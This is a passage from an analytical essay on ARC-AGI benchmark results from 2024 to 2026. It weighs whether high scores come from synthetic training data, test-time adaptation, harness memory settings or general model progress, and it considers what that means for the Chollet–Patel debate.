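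The survey concludes from that year's contest that adapting at test time matters more than the scale of earlier training. The results support the claim that test-time adaptation matters better than the claim that it matters more than the scale of earlier training, because the leading systems had also trained on synthetic tasks and the contest had no otherwise identical entry without that training. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, a 2025 paper, credits the combination of synthetic tasks and test-time adaptation with raising scores on ARC-AGI-1 from roughly 20–30% to above 40%.

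In 2025, NVARC, whose members Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget work at NVIDIA, followed the ARChitects' 2024 design, including its test-time training and search. The team used a newer language model and trained it on a large collection of synthetic puzzles, Re-ARC, and two smaller sets of ARC-style tasks. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize, whereas the 2024 system scored 2.5% on the semi-private set.

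Since the test-time method stayed much the same, most of that improvement probably came from the new model, the new practice material or both, but the contest results can't separate their effects. The improvement is evidence that practice matters, as Patel's side would expect, but Chollet also said that someone might beat the benchmark through such practice. In 2025, the ARChitects switched to a model that starts with a masked answer grid, fills it in and then improves its own guesses, and they again fine-tuned it on ARC-like problems.

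The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize had announced that the grand prize would go to the top score. Yi-Chia Chen won it with 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Four teams passed 85%, and Tufa Labs came second (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

Faisal attributes the year's progress in general terms to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Neither article describes the winners' training data or explains what Chen's system does at test time, so the 2026 scores are not yet evidence that synthetic tasks or test-time training helped. The winning solutions are open source and run offline, so other researchers can retrain them without synthetic tasks, or switch off any test-time training, and see how much of the 91.25% score remains.

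## High scores without a purpose-built set of synthetic tasks

Chollet told Patel that he wanted to see a high score from a model whose developers had not tried to anticipate the test in training. Most contest winners do not meet that condition, because their developers trained them on ARC-like puzzles for the contest. Very small networks that learned from little more than the published puzzles are better candidates, as are the general-purpose models that AI companies build.

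### Small networks trained on the published puzzles

CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu, starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's demonstrations, on the principle that a simple description will usually give the right answer for the test grid too. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. A system can therefore solve a fifth of that set without training on any other puzzle, although Liao and Gu did build some of the puzzles' symmetries into the network.

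Other small networks practise on the published puzzles and score higher.

| System | Parameters | What it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Public ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Mithil Vakde's transformer | – | Public ARC puzzles and ConceptARC, a smaller hand-made set | 44% | 7% |
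| Vision ARC | 18 million | "ARC-only data", then each test puzzle's demonstrations | 54.5% | – |

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model makes a first guess at the answer, updates its internal state several times, revises the guess, and repeats this up to 16 times. It trains on a small pool of puzzles, but for about 750,000 updates of 768 examples each, or some 576 million examples, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. These examples are mostly rotated and recoloured versions of the same puzzles, so they add no new rules.

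Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Like the Tiny Recursive Model and Zhao and colleagues' network, it learns from the test puzzles' demonstration pairs during its main training. Critics accused Vakde of training on the test. He rejected this, but conceded that learning from all the test puzzles at once differs from test-time training on one puzzle at a time.

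That concession matters because the network solved only 20% of the puzzles, the same as CompressARC, when Vakde trained it on each one separately. More than half of the 44% therefore came from learning across puzzles. The experiment does not show how much the network learned from the published training puzzles and how much it learned from the other test puzzles' demonstrations.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats each grid as an image and reports the best ARC-AGI-1 score in the table. "ARC-only data" excludes web text but could include new examples generated for ARC's own training tasks.

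Scores on public puzzles can also overstate these networks' ability. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, on which the Tiny Recursive Model builds, scored 32% on the semi-private evaluation set, compared with a claimed 41% on the public one.

Even with that discount, these networks do about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as Jack Cole's system did in June 2024, without millions of synthetic tasks. This weakens the idea that such scores require a large set of synthetic tasks. But none of the networks scores near 85%, and they mostly fail on ARC-AGI-2. Zhao and colleagues' network has the best ARC-AGI-2 result without synthetic data, 18.61% on the public evaluation set.

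### GPT-4o and o3

Within days of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt got much better results from an existing general model by changing the procedure. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he gave GPT-4o each puzzle as images and text and had it write about 8,000 Python programs to solve it. His software ran the programs on the demonstrations, kept those that worked, and used them to answer the test grid. This solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles he tried. He later scored 43% on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, according to Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the semi-private set when answering directly. Berman then reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

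Greenblatt had not trained GPT-4o on anything, though he spent about six days on the prompts and the procedure, and that work accounts for part of the score. He took the result as evidence against Chollet's remark that language models are "not actually learning anything" when they answer. Eight thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have got close to the rule from the demonstrations. That argument is sound, but it shows only a weak form of learning, since GPT-4o needed thousands of attempts and a program to check them. The result also fits Chollet's view that language models should guide a search for programs.

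OpenAI's o3 was a bigger surprise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the two settings in which a preview version was tested in December 2024, six months after the interview.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Semi-private score | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the leaderboard's limit | 6 | $26 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| About 172 times the computing | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

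Chollet had doubted that any model would reach 80% within a year. With enough computing power, o3 reached it in half that time, though it scored below 80% when kept within the leaderboard's cost limit. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

In his analysis, Chollet conceded that o3 was a genuine breakthrough and could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 later scored far below that.

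He also explained the result in a way that was consistent with his theory, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. In his account, o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning until it finds one that works as a program for the puzzle, and GPT-4 could not have achieved the same result with any amount of extra computing. If so, o3 supports his claim that models need to search at test time, and is evidence against the idea that making the same models bigger would be enough.

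OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set. ARC's makers publish that set so that solvers can learn the format and the core knowledge from it. The 300 puzzles gave o3 some preparation for the test, but they were far fewer than the millions Chollet had in mind. Chollet said at the time that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the 300 puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much they contributed to its score. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so its lower scores don't show how much the puzzles contributed either.

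### Today's models and the charge of overfitting

General models have since reached nearly perfect scores on both grid benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten entries on that page have the same 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the older benchmark no longer separates the leading models. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score of any commercial model ARC Prize had verified, at 37.6%.

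A general model also beat a specialist on the contest's own hardware. Nguyen and Trinh took Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open reasoning model, and removed parts of it to fit that hardware, using ARC training puzzles to help decide which parts to keep. With a tool for checking the programs it wrote, the model scored 56.67% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. The NVARC model, trained on millions of ARC samples, averaged 33.06% in the best configuration found.

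Chollet and his co-authors think many of these general models have practised on ARC-like tasks. If none had, the dispute would be nearly over. Their *ARC Prize 2025* report argues that leading models now show "knowledge-dependent overfitting". An ordinary overfitted model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. A reasoning model can adapt a little, so it can also solve new puzzles close to those it knows. Overlap between training and test puzzles therefore helps it more than it would help an ordinary model.

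Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In ARC's colour code, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included the phrases "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The model had evidently seen enough ARC material to recognise the format and supply the colours.

This is good evidence that ARC data was in Gemini's training, but weak evidence about what produced the score. The colour code appears throughout public discussion of ARC, and knowing that 3 means green does not help anyone find a puzzle's rule. A model could learn the code from a few hundred published puzzles without seeing a synthetic one. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting is deliberate, or measure how much it helps.

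Vakde offers broader evidence for the same suspicion. He cites the early collapse of reasoning models on ARC-AGI-2 and notes that language models without extended reasoning still score in single digits there. He infers that the gains come from later training, probably on synthetic ARC data. This inference is weak because the same gap would appear if extended reasoning let a model work out unfamiliar rules, which is how *ARC-AGI-3* explains it.

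Another approach tests whether a model that gives the right grid has understood the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) gives models five other tests of each rule, called definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort produced the right grid 87.6% of the time but passed all five tests on only 37.6% of tasks. Most of that gap comes from requiring five passes at once, since five independent tests with the model's individual pass rates would give about 30%. Its results on single tests are more informative. It scored 71.5% on classification and 66.8% on definition, well below its score for grids, but 91% on inversion. Its grasp of the rules was uneven, which is compatible with either man's account of how it got them.

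Only the developers can settle how much their models trained on ARC-like tasks. A model that has read a few hundred ARC puzzles on GitHub and one that has trained on ten million generated ones could both score 95%, so outsiders could not tell them apart by score. A useful test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with ARC-like data and one without.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

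ARC Prize responded by changing the format in ARC-AGI-3. The player faces a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must discover even what each key does, and each later level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones. A model trained on every possible pair of input and output grids would still have to work out which key to press and what it was supposed to achieve.

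The designers also tried to make the hidden games hard to anticipate from the public ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly use different mechanics. As they had for ARC-AGI-2, the designers looked for pairs that a single program could solve. They treated two games as probably too alike if that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

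The score measures how quickly a player learns. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical first-time human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A model could therefore finish several games and still score close to zero if it used far more actions than a person would.

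| 2026 | Model | Set-up | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | – | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 but could hardly play the games in the new format. This seemed at first to confirm Chollet's suspicion that its skill was specific to grid puzzles. However, part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves.

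OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester.

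OpenAI stood to gain from that result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results from both its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model keeps, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

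ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. Of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% between July and September, the new model therefore accounts for the rise to 62.7%, with the standard harness used throughout, and better memory accounts for the rest.

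The adapter helps the model remember what it has worked out while playing. It contains no strategies for the games, so the better memory doesn't give the model answers. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly at the games.

### Did the developers train on similar games?

The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is harder to interpret, because it came from a new model, which its developer could have trained on lookalike games. ARC Prize foresaw this in *ARC-AGI-3*, where it classes training on many generated lookalikes as overfitting and promises to discount it on the official leaderboard "to the extent possible". The qualification matters because ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's training data. Games also suit the way developers train reasoning models, because a program can check whether the player has won.

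The speed of the improvement doesn't show whether the high scores came from training on synthetic tasks. In March, Google's and Anthropic's best models scored half a percent or less. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%. Three companies could have built lookalike games over the summer, or they could have made general advances in exploring and planning, which their models also need for office work and programming.

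The way Astra played is better evidence. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each unfamiliar game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan ahead. Astra could have learned this habit from imitation games, but it had to discover the rules of a hidden game with new mechanics by playing it. In Chollet's terms, that is adaptation to something new. A critic could still argue, much as Chollet did about language models in 2024, that the hidden mechanics were recombinations of ones Astra had practised.

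Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so reasoning alone may not explain its high scores. Either the model can learn a game from the record of its moves without lengthy reasoning, or it had already learned how to play such games before the test. The first explanation would support Patel's view that large models generalize from the information they are given, while the second would support Chollet's suspicion about training.

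Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and had become much better at learning unfamiliar environments efficiently. By ARC Prize's own definition, matching human efficiency on games seen for the first time counts as beating ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's test for AGI is stricter. In his analysis of o3, he said AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A perfect score on one set of games cannot meet that standard, because someone may still be able to design another set that people can play and Astra can't.
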